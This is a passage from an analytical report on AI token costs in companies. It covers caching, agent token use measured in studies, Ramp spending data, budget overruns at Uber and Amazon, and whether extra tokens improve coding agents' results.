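| Cache writes | 118,000 | $3.75 | $0.44 |
| Cache reads | 3,332,000 | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| Output | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 3,470,000 | | $1.74 |

On the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, every price was two thirds higher, which makes the totals $17.75 and $2.90.

Caching cuts the price by five sixths here, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that it does not reduce the number of tokens processed. Rereading old context is still the largest item, at 57% of the cached bill. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, rereading made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, newly processed input 29.2%, and output 11.2%.

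The discount disappears if the provider has deleted the stored results, which happens when people take breaks. *TokTier* (2026) uses the same records and calculates that the cached share of a step's input falls from 96% after a pause of under a minute to 70% after five to 15 minutes, and to 17% after more than an hour. If the developer in the example goes to lunch after step 25, the provider has to store 68,000 tokens again at $3.75 per million instead of reading them at $0.30. The break adds $0.23, or 13%, to the bill. Zhu and colleagues estimate that pauses like this accounted for at most 12.8% of all costs in their data.

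Changing models mid-session has a similar effect, because one model cannot use another's stored results. Liu and colleagues found that the cached share averaged 90% while Copilot worked on a single request, 55% when the user sent a new request, and 8% after a change of model. Switching to a cheaper model mid-session therefore saves nothing until that model has processed the conversation so far at its full input price.

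### What real runs use

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that check each repair. The researchers ran the OpenHands agent four times on each problem with each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2. The average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question that tested reasoning about code.

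The two ratios help explain why bills jumped when employees moved from chatbots to agents. They compare mostly different jobs, since most people in the chats weren't repairing whole software projects, so they don't mean that an agent uses 1,200 times the tokens for the same job. Someone who attempted such a repair through a chatbot would have to paste in the files, run the tests and paste back the errors by hand, and would use far more tokens than an ordinary chat does.

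Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Bai and colleagues found that for Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from setup to the final summary. In a run they traced step by step, the cost of rereading rose slowly, while sudden jumps came from opening new files, running tests or writing long scripts.

Token use also varied widely between models. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use was roughly the same on the 230 problems that all eight solved. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

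This is the closest thing in these measurements to the "looping" that George Sivulka described in the essay behind Fortune's article, although rereading a file after changing it can be sensible. In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found that a tool failed in 9% of requests, and that retries multiplied the computing for those requests by up to four. Even if all of them had used four times the normal amount, the excess would have been about a fifth of the total, well below Sivulka's claim that 80% of tokens do nothing. But this estimate covers only the waste from failed tools, and an agent can also waste tokens by doing unneeded work without errors.

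At list prices, the median session in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70 because the most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each. The cheaper half of sessions accounted for at most about 3% of the total cost, so a company trying to explain its bill should start with the small number of very long sessions. At the average cost, the $1 million monthly bill in Fortune's article would pay for about 103,000 sessions. A firm with 1,000 regular users would reach that number if each ran five sessions per working day.

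These developers were computer scientists who study how to run AI models, and they may use agents more heavily than most. But Copilot's users also differed widely. Their median session had 15 calls to a model, and their average session had 41. Liu and colleagues report two figures for the median request's input, 160,000 and 228,000 tokens. They also sorted users into five types, and the average request ranged from 23,000 tokens for the lightest users to 1.1 million for the heaviest.

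### Writing the code is the cheap part

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measures how many tokens AI agents use at each stage of building software. The study used ChatDev, which imitates a software company by giving several agents roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. Running on GPT-5, the agents built 30 small programs, from a Fibonacci calculator to a chess game. On average, design took 2.4% of the tokens, writing the first version of the code took 8.6%, and review, in which the programmer and reviewer agents pass the code back and forth, took 59.4%.

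Input made up 53.9% of the tokens, a much smaller share than in the other studies, probably because these programs were small and new, so there was little existing code to read. By contrast, in Bai and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, Sonnet 4.5 used 30% of its steps to explore the code before the repair, 34% to make the repair and 17% to check it.

Salim and colleagues treat the cost of review as a sign of inefficiency. They may be right, since the agents sent each other all the code even for minor corrections, but they did not measure how much the review improved the programs. Human teams also spend a lot of time checking and correcting code. The 59.4% figure comes from only 30 tasks and one unusually verbose system, so it suggests that checking can cost several times as much as writing, but it should not be taken as a typical share for coding agents.

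### Two runs of the same task

An agent given the same task twice will not use the same number of tokens, because the model's choices are partly random and an early choice affects the later ones. The size of the difference is less clear. Bai and colleagues are often cited for saying that runs of one task can differ by a factor of 30. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, reports a spread of only 1.34.

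The two numbers measure different things. The factor of 30 appears in the earlier paper's abstract and introduction as an upper limit. It is presumably the gap in the most extreme of 4,000 sets of four runs, one set for each pairing of 500 problems with eight models. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, according to the results section. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run is from the middle. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount.

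With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the factor of two in the earlier study. The two papers' results are roughly consistent for ordinary runs but not for extreme ones, since a 30-fold gap would be practically impossible if Smékal's spread applied everywhere.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of that. Smékal tested one model, Kimi K3, on five problems, and it solved four of them at least 98% of the time. He stopped any run that reached 120 turns or $4. The 500 problems in the earlier study included 100 that no model solved, and models tended to keep working on those. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on them than on the problems every model solved, while GPT-5 used fewer than 500,000 more.

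Ordinary variation between runs has little effect on a company's monthly bill. If 10,000 independent runs a month vary as much as Smékal's did, the total will typically be within about 0.3% of its expected value, so this variation cannot explain a bill that doubles. Rare runaway runs are a greater concern, but a spending limit on each run caps what they can cost.

Expensive tasks are also hard to identify in advance. When Bai and colleagues had agents estimate their own token use before starting, the estimates were too low for every model and had a correlation with actual use of 0.39 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match. Human judgment of difficulty was only a weak guide. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. A trial run worked better. Smékal used one run costing $0.11 to predict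 what a new task would cost with other descriptions and settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial.

### What makes a run cheaper

Smékal mainly tested whether a better task description saves money. He wrote each of his five problems in 12 ways. The fullest version had eight parts, including requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behaviour. The others left out one or more parts or replaced the description altogether. He ran each version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, for 2,700 runs in total.

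Cutting the full description down to a short account of what the user needs raised the cost by an average of 29.7%. The cost rose for all five problems, by between 13% and 115%, and with so few problems the average is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%). Removing most single parts of the description made no measurable difference, but without the concrete examples of correct behaviour the agent needed 7% more turns. Removing the abstract success criteria, which described the same behaviour in general terms, had no measurable effect.

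A rough description sometimes cost less than a polished one. On four of the five problems at low effort, the cheapest realistic description was the raw output of the failing test, which a hurried engineer might paste in. That output has little structure, but it shows exactly what is wrong. Telling the agent the precise fix cost only 5% to 19% as much as giving it the full description, but an engineer who already knows the fix has little need for the agent.

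Thinking effort made a much bigger difference. The typical run cost $0.12 at the lowest setting and $0.56 at the highest. Low effort can't have hurt much on the four problems that Kimi K3 nearly always solved. Its success rate on them was at least 98% across the three settings combined, so it must have been at least 94% at the lowest. Leaving out good examples added 20% to the number of turns at low effort. At the highest setting it added 2%, presumably because the model worked out the missing details anyway.

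These results partly support Sivulka's argument about vague briefs. A brief that shows what finished work looks like does save money, but a poor one cost only about 30% more here, far less than a runaway loop would. His clients' agents may well do worse, because an agent fixing a bug can recover a missing detail by reading the code and running the tests, while one asked to write "a market report" has nothing to test its work against.

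The studies disagree about whether to shorten what the model reads or what it writes. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens in Smékal's runs but 51% of the cost. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it made up 11% of the cost. The harness probably explains much of the difference. Smékal's used only about 1,100 tokens of standing instructions, and most runs were fairly short, so there was little old context to pay for. In the Claude Code runs that Weinberger and Hozez analysed, the standing instructions and tool descriptions alone accounted for about 75% of the cost, so asking for shorter answers would have saved little. Finishing in fewer steps saves money with either kind of harness, because every step adds output and sends the context again.

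### What Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens cost

In the example above, the same 3.47 million tokens cost $1.74 with caching and $10.65 without it. The cost of the 60.2 trillion tokens on Meta's employee leaderboard is much more uncertain. The Pragmatic Engineer priced them at $900 million, which works out to about $15 per million tokens, Sonnet 4.6's output price in June. The same tokens would cost $181 million at the $3 price for ordinary input and $18 million at the $0.30 price for cached input.

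None of the three is realistic on its own, because real use is a mixture. Zhu and colleagues' sessions used about 55 billion tokens and would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or $0.73 per million. At that rate, Meta's tokens would cost about $44 million, a twentieth of the published figure. The top user's 281 billion tokens would cost about $206,000 instead of $4.2 million.

This estimate assumes that the leaderboard counted cached input. If it didn't, the comparable rate is about $16 per million tokens, because the whole cost is divided among a small number of counted tokens. At that rate, Meta's bill would be about $960 million, and the newsletter's figure would be roughly right.

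The lower estimate is more likely. Meta's employees averaged about 700 million tokens in the month, while the developers in the *TraceLab* data averaged very roughly 160 million a month with cached input and 7 million without it. Meta's staff could plausibly have used four times as much as those developers during a competition, but 100 times as much is hard to believe when the average includes people who don't write code. One of the leaderboard's titles was "Cache Wizard", which also suggests it tracked caching. Meta's actual bill could still differ considerably from $44 million, depending on which models employees used and what discounts Meta had negotiated.

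An agent's bill can rise even when its tools return fewer tokens. When Weinberger and Hozez tested a tool that cut the text other tools returned to the agent by 38.4%, the cost of the tasks rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes took extra steps to look for the missing text, and each extra step sent the whole context again.

Token counts are more reliable for comparing people within one company. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Ranking them by tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by the credits the company was charged, with a correlation of 0.97. Nearly all the tokens came from the same two agents, so most engineers probably had a similar mix of cached input, new input and output. A leaderboard like Meta's may therefore have correctly identified the employees whose AI use cost the most,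 even though its token totals were a poor guide to how much it cost.

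## How far company AI bills rose, and whether they fell again

Company spending on AI rose many times over between early 2025 and summer 2026. Growth then nearly stopped, but payment records show no collapse. Companies kept using more tokens, but from August falling prices cancelled out most of the increase.

### What makes up a bill

When a company pays by the token, its bill is the product of four numbers:

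bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose 100 employees each ask a chatbot 200 questions a month, at 5,000 tokens a question, for a total of 100 million tokens. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) gives an average price of $2.50 per million tokens for March 2025, so the monthly bill is $250. A year later, 150 employees each use AI for 200 tasks a month, but some of the tasks now go to agents, and the average task takes 200,000 tokens. The company uses 6 billion tokens a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives a lower price of $1.15 per million for March 2026, but the bill is still $6,900, almost 28 times as large.

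According to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, token use among businesses that had connected their AI accounts to its software grew 11-fold from January 2025 to April 2026, while their spending grew six-fold, so the average price they paid per token must have fallen by about 45%.

Ramp does not break down the 11-fold growth by users, tasks and tokens per task. Tokens per task probably grew most, since an agent resends its context at every step. The Next Web reports that agentic tools use 18.6 times as many tokens per developer, and that an interaction cost $0.04 in 2023, while the agent run that replaced it cost about $1.20 in 2026. The agents in both comparisons were probably also doing more ambitious work.

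Employees still seem to start most of this work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business token use follows the working week. Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock would push Sunday's share of tokens towards one seventh, or 14.3%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an automated customer service agent also has less to do when customers are at home. The fall may only mean that ordinary office staff, who use AI mainly on weekdays, had joined the enthusiasts who were also using it at weekends.

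Companies also moved to more expensive models. Premium models' share of token costs rose from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026, and Ramp calls such upgrades the biggest cause of unexpected cost increases. But its figures suggest that the upgrades raised total costs much less than the 11-fold rise in tokens did. Premium models handled 45.8% of tokens in April, so a premium token cost about 1.5 times as much as other tokens. At that ratio, the shift would have raised the average price per token by about a fifth.

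### Falling prices and the Jevons paradox

In April 2025, Ramp published the best-known price figure, a drop from about $10 to $2.50 per million tokens. It covers the year to March 2025, before tokenmaxxing began. More than a year later, State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) presented the figure as the current price and compared it with the 2026 budget overruns.

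YipitData, a market research firm, found that the effective price of a token fell by 39% in the second half of 2025 but by only 6% in early 2026, when the bills jumped. Ramp's price index reached its 2026 peak in March. Companies that were used to steadily cheaper tokens lost most of that relief just as their use of agents grew rapidly.

Spending can rise while prices fall because of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given job, yet Britain's coal consumption soared because cheaper steam power made many more uses worthwhile. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw the same effect with tokens.

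How a price change affects total spending depends on elasticity, the percentage change in use for each one percent change in price. If the price halves, use has to double for spending to stay the same. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much in total.

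The lower price doesn't explain all of that growth. Spending also grew in months when prices were flat or rising, which the Jevons paradox can't explain. Models improved, and agents became able to do jobs that nobody would have given a chatbot at any price. Bain's analysts cite companies upgrading to newer models and using more tokens per query. In early 2026, employers were also rewarding AI use for its own sake.

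Prices fell quickly again in the autumn, which allowed a better test of the theory. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reported that the average price per token fell 21% in a month, while October's token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Customers must have used between 27% and 29% more tokens, a large increase but only just enough to keep spending from falling.

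By October Slok was much less confident. 许 reports in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that Slok thought the slowdown in spending might mean demand is unlimited only when computing is almost free, and that he described buyers as very sensitive to price. These two remarks are in tension, because price-sensitive buyers spend more in total after a price cut. They are consistent if buyers respond to price mainly by switching to a cheaper model rather than using more of the same one.

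### What Ramp's customers spend

Much of the public evidence on company AI spending comes from Ramp, the corporate card company. Its AI index uses anonymized card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US firms. According to TechInformed, AI spending here means chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, tokens bought directly from providers, and rented computing on specialized chips. Payments are better evidence than executives' recollections, but they only show what a firm bought through Ramp.

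A second set of data comes from Ramp customers who connect their AI accounts to the company's tool for tracking token costs. Bacudo (2026), in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*, reports that Ramp developed the tool with more than 1,300 businesses and says it can cut monthly spending by 12%. Ramp therefore profits from worry about AI bills, which is a reason to treat its advice with care, though its economists have also published figures that make most firms' bills look trivial.

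Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business's monthly token spending grew 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026, or about 24% a month. This is hard to reconcile with the six-fold growth in the connected accounts, which covers three more months. The two figures presumably describe different groups of firms. Either way, the average is a poor guide to what a typical company spends. Among the connected accounts in April 2026, average spending was $140,842 a month, but the median was $2,246, and a firm at the 90th percentile spent only about half the average.

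Spending per employee varies even more. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026) put monthly spending per employee at $11.38 for the median firm, $611 for the top 10% and $7,449 for the top 1%. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) converts these to annual amounts of $136, about $7,300 and almost $90,000. It labels the last amount the 99th percentile, but Ramp's figure is the median within the top 1%, so half of that group spends more.

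A firm that spends $90,000 per employee on AI may be paying partly for its customers' use. Huang and colleagues note that the heaviest spenders include start-ups whose products run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If a 20-person company sells an AI service to thousands of customers, its bill includes the tokens they all use. Those tokens are more like a cost of goods sold than an office expense, so the bill should grow when the business does well.

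Huang and colleagues interviewed a more ordinary heavy user, a travel technology company with 1,500 employees, 800 of them engineers. It spends a little under $10 million a year on AI, or about $6,700 per employee, which is close to the level of Ramp's top 10%.

Ramp's customers are also more technical than most firms. 55.9% of them paid for AI in September, while 19.8% of US businesses told the Census Bureau in spring that they had used it in the previous two weeks (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The questions differ, and other surveys give much higher figures. Atlanta Fed (2026), for example, found that 78% of US firms were using AI. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most firms use it lightly or not at all, so the typical US company had no large AI bill.

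### How Uber's budget ran out

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026) attributes this to Claude Code, and Huang and colleagues also name OpenAI's Codex. ServiceNow, which makes business software, reportedly used up its annual AI budget early too, according to Ramp.

Uber was spending at three times the planned rate on average. The reports give no dollar amount, but the timing allows a rough estimate of growth. If Uber had budgeted for December's level of spending all year, spending must have grown by about 49% a month to use up the budget by the end of April. Uber presumably budgeted for some increase, which would mean spending grew faster than that.

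An annual budget works badly for a cost that compounds monthly. If spending grew 24% a month, as it did for Ramp's average customer, a budget of 12 times December's spending would run out in mid-June. Growth is also uneven: Ramp found that the biggest spenders' costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four, so a finance department that forecasts from a quiet month could easily underestimate the next.

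Uber forecast its spending badly, but the overrun doesn't show that the tokens were wasted. A company could run out of budget because employees were wasting tokens or because they had found far more useful work for agents than anyone expected. Uber's chief operating officer had doubts about the results, and the company later capped spending.

Huang and colleagues think the press made too much of such cases. After talking to more than 50 companies, they blamed the trouble at Uber and Meta on poor incentives and loose oversight, which they did not find elsewhere. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a model of AI spending to investors and recruited some of its interviewees at an AI industry event. They also predicted in June that OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to companies would keep growing at the same pace for the foreseeable future, but the autumn figures do not seem to match that prediction.

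### From flat fees to charges by use

Under a flat fee, a customer's bill depends only on the number of users, so the provider bears the extra cost if those users start running agents all day. Under usage-based pricing, the bill also depends on how many tasks they run and how many tokens each task takes, so it can jump without any change in how people work.

State of AI reports that Anthropic moved its enterprise customers to usage-based pricing in April 2026 and that GitHub Copilot followed a few weeks later. The article misdates Ramp's price figure, so it isn't an ideal source, but Ramp's guide to April's token costs is consistent with this order because it still describes Copilot as having a fixed price per seat.

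If these dates are right, the change cannot explain much of Uber's budget problem, because Uber had used up its budget by about the end of April. The change matters more for companies whose bills jumped in May or June. Some of them were paying for use that the flat fee had previously covered, so their higher bills are not evidence that waste had suddenly increased.

### Three overruns at Amazon

The best-documented failures of cost control come from internal Amazon reports obtained by the Financial Times. The largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, was a failed $1.8 million attempt to use Claude to match author details with product listings. It ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for about five months. A project to build a financial auditing tool ran $541,000 over budget, and one to shorten delivery times ran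 $134,000 over.

An 860% overrun means the author project had a budget of about $190,000. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over the five months, the project passed its budget after 16 days, and an alert at that point would have saved about $1.6 million. Actual spending was probably less even, but the main failure was that no one compared the charges with the budget.

A company's AI spending can be hard to track. Bacudo explains that charges are often scattered across providers' dashboards, card payments and invoices, and that providers record use by API key, the code a program uses to identify itself, instead of by the manager responsible. Insiders quoted by TechRadar said that mistakes that were once trivially cheap had become catastrophically expensive as per-token charges replaced subscriptions.

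Amazon replied that it was still learning how to control such costs, and accused its critics of "cherry-picking small, isolated examples". The three overruns add up to about $2.3 million, which is tiny beside Amazon's revenue of more than $60 billion a month, but almost any mistake at the company would be. It would be more useful to compare the overruns with everything Amazon spends on such projects, but the reports don't include that total.

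None of the three cases looks like tokenmaxxing. All were budgeted projects with a business purpose, and the accounts contain no sign that anyone was trying to climb a leaderboard, so scrapping KiroRank would not have prevented them.

### Slower growth, cheaper models and a real fall

In Fortune's July article, George Sivulka claimed that tokenmaxxing spending exploded and then collapsed within a month. The closest match to that pattern is in an index of token spending from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks AI prices. 李's *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象* cites Bloomberg's report that the index nearly doubled after its launch in December, peaked in May and had fallen almost 20% by early July. That drop is too small to call a collapse. Silicon Data also says the index combines price and use, and is closer to a measure of what buyers will pay for additional tokens than of their total spending.

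Ramp's figures for monthly spending per employee show one fall, in August, after Fortune's article appeared:

| Month | Top 1% of firms | Median firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in June | $7,449 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,976 | $12 |
| August | $7,205 | – |
| September | about $9,400 | $15.39 |
| October | $10,200 | $16.32 |

The 9.7% drop in August among the top 1% of firms may be partly due to many engineers taking time off that month. Ramp's figures also get revised. It first put July at about $7,400, then raised that to almost $8,000 when more transactions arrived. The 42% jump from August to October is doubtful too, because total spending hardly moved in that period. Revisions or changes in which firms make up the top 1% probably account for some of the jump.

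Total spending is a better guide to whether the boom ended. 许 reports that Ramp found almost no growth in token spending in August and September, then a new high in early October that was only 1.5% above August's peak. Kharazian reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October as a whole, to another record. At that rate, spending would grow about 22% in a year, compared with 13-fold growth in the year to January 2026. Growth therefore slowed enormously, but companies mostly kept spending at a very high level.

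Cheaper models explain part of the slowdown. According to Ramp, frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, and some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. But this shift can't explain most of the slowdown. In April, Ramp's customers paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.62 for Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, reducing the frontier share from 53% to 45% lowers the average price per token by only about 4%.

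Providers' price cuts were much larger. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that between August 1 and early September the effective price fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. These cuts could have lowered a customer's bill even if the customer changed nothing.

Spending does seem to have fallen among engineers, the group most associated with tokenmaxxing. Kharazian found that engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and that their spending was below its summer highs even though they were using more tokens. Customer support made up much of the difference, with its share rising from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. This is a different kind of demand from engineers competing on a leaderboard, because a support department's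 bill depends largely on how many customers write in.

OpenAI's results also fit badly with a summer collapse. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that enterprise revenue had grown 32% from June to July, the same period in which Sivulka was describing a collapse. Friar has a strong incentive to stress good news, and Roytburg notes that the growth seems to have come from a larger market share, so some of it may be business that Anthropic lost. Friar also said she would love "to get us away from token-counting" and charge business customers for completed work, which would shift the risk of an agent wasting tokens from customers back to OpenAI.

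### How much of the providers' sales was waste

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue came from useless tokens. The best available clue concerns Meta, which had the most extreme known leaderboard. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's sales. If half of Meta's use was padding, which is a high guess, that padding made up 1.5% to 2.5% of Anthropic's sales.

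Meta's true share could be well below 3% if Huang and colleagues' estimate of it assumes list prices. They put Meta's use at no less than roughly $50,000 per employee a year at list price. The estimate of $44 million a month for Meta's tokens, which allows for cached input, works out to about $6,200 per employee a year.

Other companies also had leaderboards or targets for AI use. If Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce each bought as much from Anthropic as Meta did, and all four wasted half of it, the wasted spending would make up between 6% and 10% of Anthropic's sales. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would make up the loss of those sales in a month or two.

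These guesses are less secure because a small share of customers provides much of the revenue. Kharazian says that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. 许 reports a lower figure from YipitData for Anthropic, whose top 1% of customers provided 46% of revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. Anthropic's prospectus shows that two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. They may well be companies that build coding tools on Claude, in which case any padding by those tools' users would appear only as part of the two companies' spending.

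The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon came down in April and May, which allows a rough check on how much rewards for token use had added to AI providers' sales. If they accounted for a large part, revenue should have dipped soon afterwards, but OpenAI's revenue rose by 32% in July. That growth could easily have hidden the loss of 5% of sales as companies stopped padding their token use, but it probably would not have hidden the loss of half.

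All of this concerns only tokens that employees wasted to raise their counts. Agents that were meant to do useful work but failed, like the one matching authors at Amazon, may well have cost more.

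## Whether more tokens give better results on one task

On software tasks with a checkable answer, extra tokens improve results at first, but the gains shrink as more are used. An agent that gets several fresh attempts at each problem solves more problems, but its longest individual runs succeed no more often than moderately long ones. Most of the experiments measure success by running tests on the finished code, so they can't show whether the extra tokens made the code clearer or easier to maintain.

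### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Bai and colleagues ranked each agent's four runs of a problem from cheapest to most expensive and compared their success rates. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, and the two more expensive groups did no better than the second-cheapest. When they ranked runs by output tokens alone, success declined among the runs with the most tokens.

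Hard problems take longer and fail more often, which makes spending look harmful when runs of different problems are compared. Comparing runs of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of luck. An agent that misreads a bug at the start needs more steps to recover, so its run is long because it went wrong. Stopping it halfway would save money but wouldn't make it succeed. A high token count is therefore not a sign of a good result, though some of the later tokens in a long run may still have been useful.

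Giving an agent more attempts at the same task is a cleaner test. *FC-SWE* (2026), which proposes a way of training coding agents, allowed up to 11 attempts at each of 500 tasks and counted the tokens up to the first success. Before the training, the model needed five attempts and 8.22 million tokens per task to solve at least half of the tasks, and ten attempts and 13.57 million tokens per task to solve at least 60%. The extra tokens solved more tasks, but each additional solved task took about 54 million tokens, compared with roughly 16 million for each one in the first half.

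Training made a bigger difference than retrying. The trained model reached 60% with 5.08 million tokens per task, which is fewer than the untrained model needed to reach 50%. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize the first success. A company without good tests would still have to pay for further attempts, or ask an engineer to read several proposed fixes.

### Where the extra tokens went

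Bai and colleagues found that in the more expensive runs, agents much more often reopened files they had already read and edited files they had already changed. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing this and similar research, add that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, partly because agents are bad at recognizing when they are stuck.

They can also be bad at recognizing when they have finished. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming contest problems in each of four languages. The agents could see and run all the tests. Afterwards the researchers tested every version of each program, which showed when the agent had first reached a correct one. The medians for successful runs in Python were:

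| Model | Output tokens up to the first correct program | Output tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1,820 | 3,628 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1,756 | 294 |
| GLM-5.2 | 758 | 117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 878 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | 606 | 42 |

Gemma, a small Google model that people can run on their own machines, wrote twice as much after solving the problem as before. GPT-5.5 wrote little after solving it beyond a message saying it had finished. Gemma's extra work sometimes made the result worse. In one run, it had a correct program on the second turn but kept polishing it and ran out of time before submitting. In another, it tried to speed up a correct program and eventually submitted a broken one.

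Companies with large AI bills mostly pay for models like GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, so polishing finished work may be a small part of their spending. But the problems tested were short and had a clear signal to stop. Wu and colleagues expect more of this waste in ordinary software projects, though they didn't test any.

On the same problem, agents also wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens in OCaml, a less common programming language, as in Python. Accuracy was similar in the two languages for every model except Gemma, which did much worse in OCaml. Much of the extra text came from repairing errors, including code that would not compile. A team that works in OCaml could therefore rank higher on a token leaderboard without working harder or getting better results.

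### A formal definition of token maxing

Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, define token maxing as a pattern in how an AI system develops from one version to the next, rather than as something employees do. Q is the quality of the system's work, from 0 to 1, and τ is the number of tokens it uses per completed task. A new version is a case of token maxing if it uses more tokens than the old one and

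(Q_new − Q_old) / (τ_new − τ_old) < Q_old / τ_old

The left side is the quality that each added token brings. The right side is the average quality per token of the old version.

Suppose an agent scores 0.60 with 10,000 tokens per task, an average of 0.06 per thousand tokens. The next version scores 0.66 with 15,000 tokens. The extra 5,000 tokens raised the score by only 0.012 per thousand, a fifth of the old average, so this is token maxing. The new version used 50% more tokens, so its score would have had to be at least 50% higher, or 0.90, to avoid the label.

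This makes the definition very easy to meet. An agent that already scores 0.95 can improve by only about 5%, so an upgrade that uses 10% more tokens is token maxing even if it eliminates every remaining error. The repeated attempts in *FC-SWE* also meet the definition, but they may still be worth paying for despite their falling returns. At $0.73 per million tokens, the average in the *TraceLab* sessions, each additional solved task would cost about $39, which could easily be less than the cost of an engineer's time.

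The paper's main experiment changed only the harness. Ali and colleagues compared the old and new harnesses of their employer, Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses. Six models did the same 22 office tasks, such as answering questions about a contract, with both harnesses, and other language models graded the results.

| Average per task | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14,200 | 8,800 |
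| Cost | $0.21 | $0.12 |
| Median time | 48 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Quality | 0.78 | 0.81 |

They treat the difference in quality as no change because 22 tasks are too few to measure it. The old harness sent about 49 kilobytes of standing instructions on every turn. The new one summarizes old history and moves long tool results into files that the model can open if needed. On average, 38% of the old harness's tokens made no difference to quality that the graders could detect. That is a lot of waste, but less than half of the 80% that George Sivulka claimed.

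Quality fell in some cases, which the average doesn't show. On the most expensive task, which involved multi-step research, the cost fell from $0.61 to $0.33, but quality fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Qwen 3.6 also did slightly worse overall with the new harness. Either some of the tokens that were cut had been useful, or weaker models struggled with the new harness's more complicated tools.

Writer sells the new harness, so it has an interest in these results. It chose its own old harness as the comparison and ran it only once. If the old harness was inefficient, the savings would look large. Some outside evidence does suggest that the choice of harness affects cost. Agarwal and colleagues cite a practitioner's test in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses using the same model.

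### Employees told to use more tokens

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing tokenmaxxing as companies practised it, but with simulated employees. One language model played an employee and gave a software task to a second model, the agent. The employee read each reply and either accepted the work or asked for more. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the employee and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent.

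The researchers told some employees to maximize tokens by asking for edge cases, extra tests, documentation and deeper explanations. They told the others to get a correct solution at minimum cost and never ask for extras. Both groups had the same 14 personality profiles and the same 15 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. Neither the employee nor the agent could see the tests that decided whether the final code worked.

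| | Told to maximize tokens | Told to be frugal |
|---|---|---|
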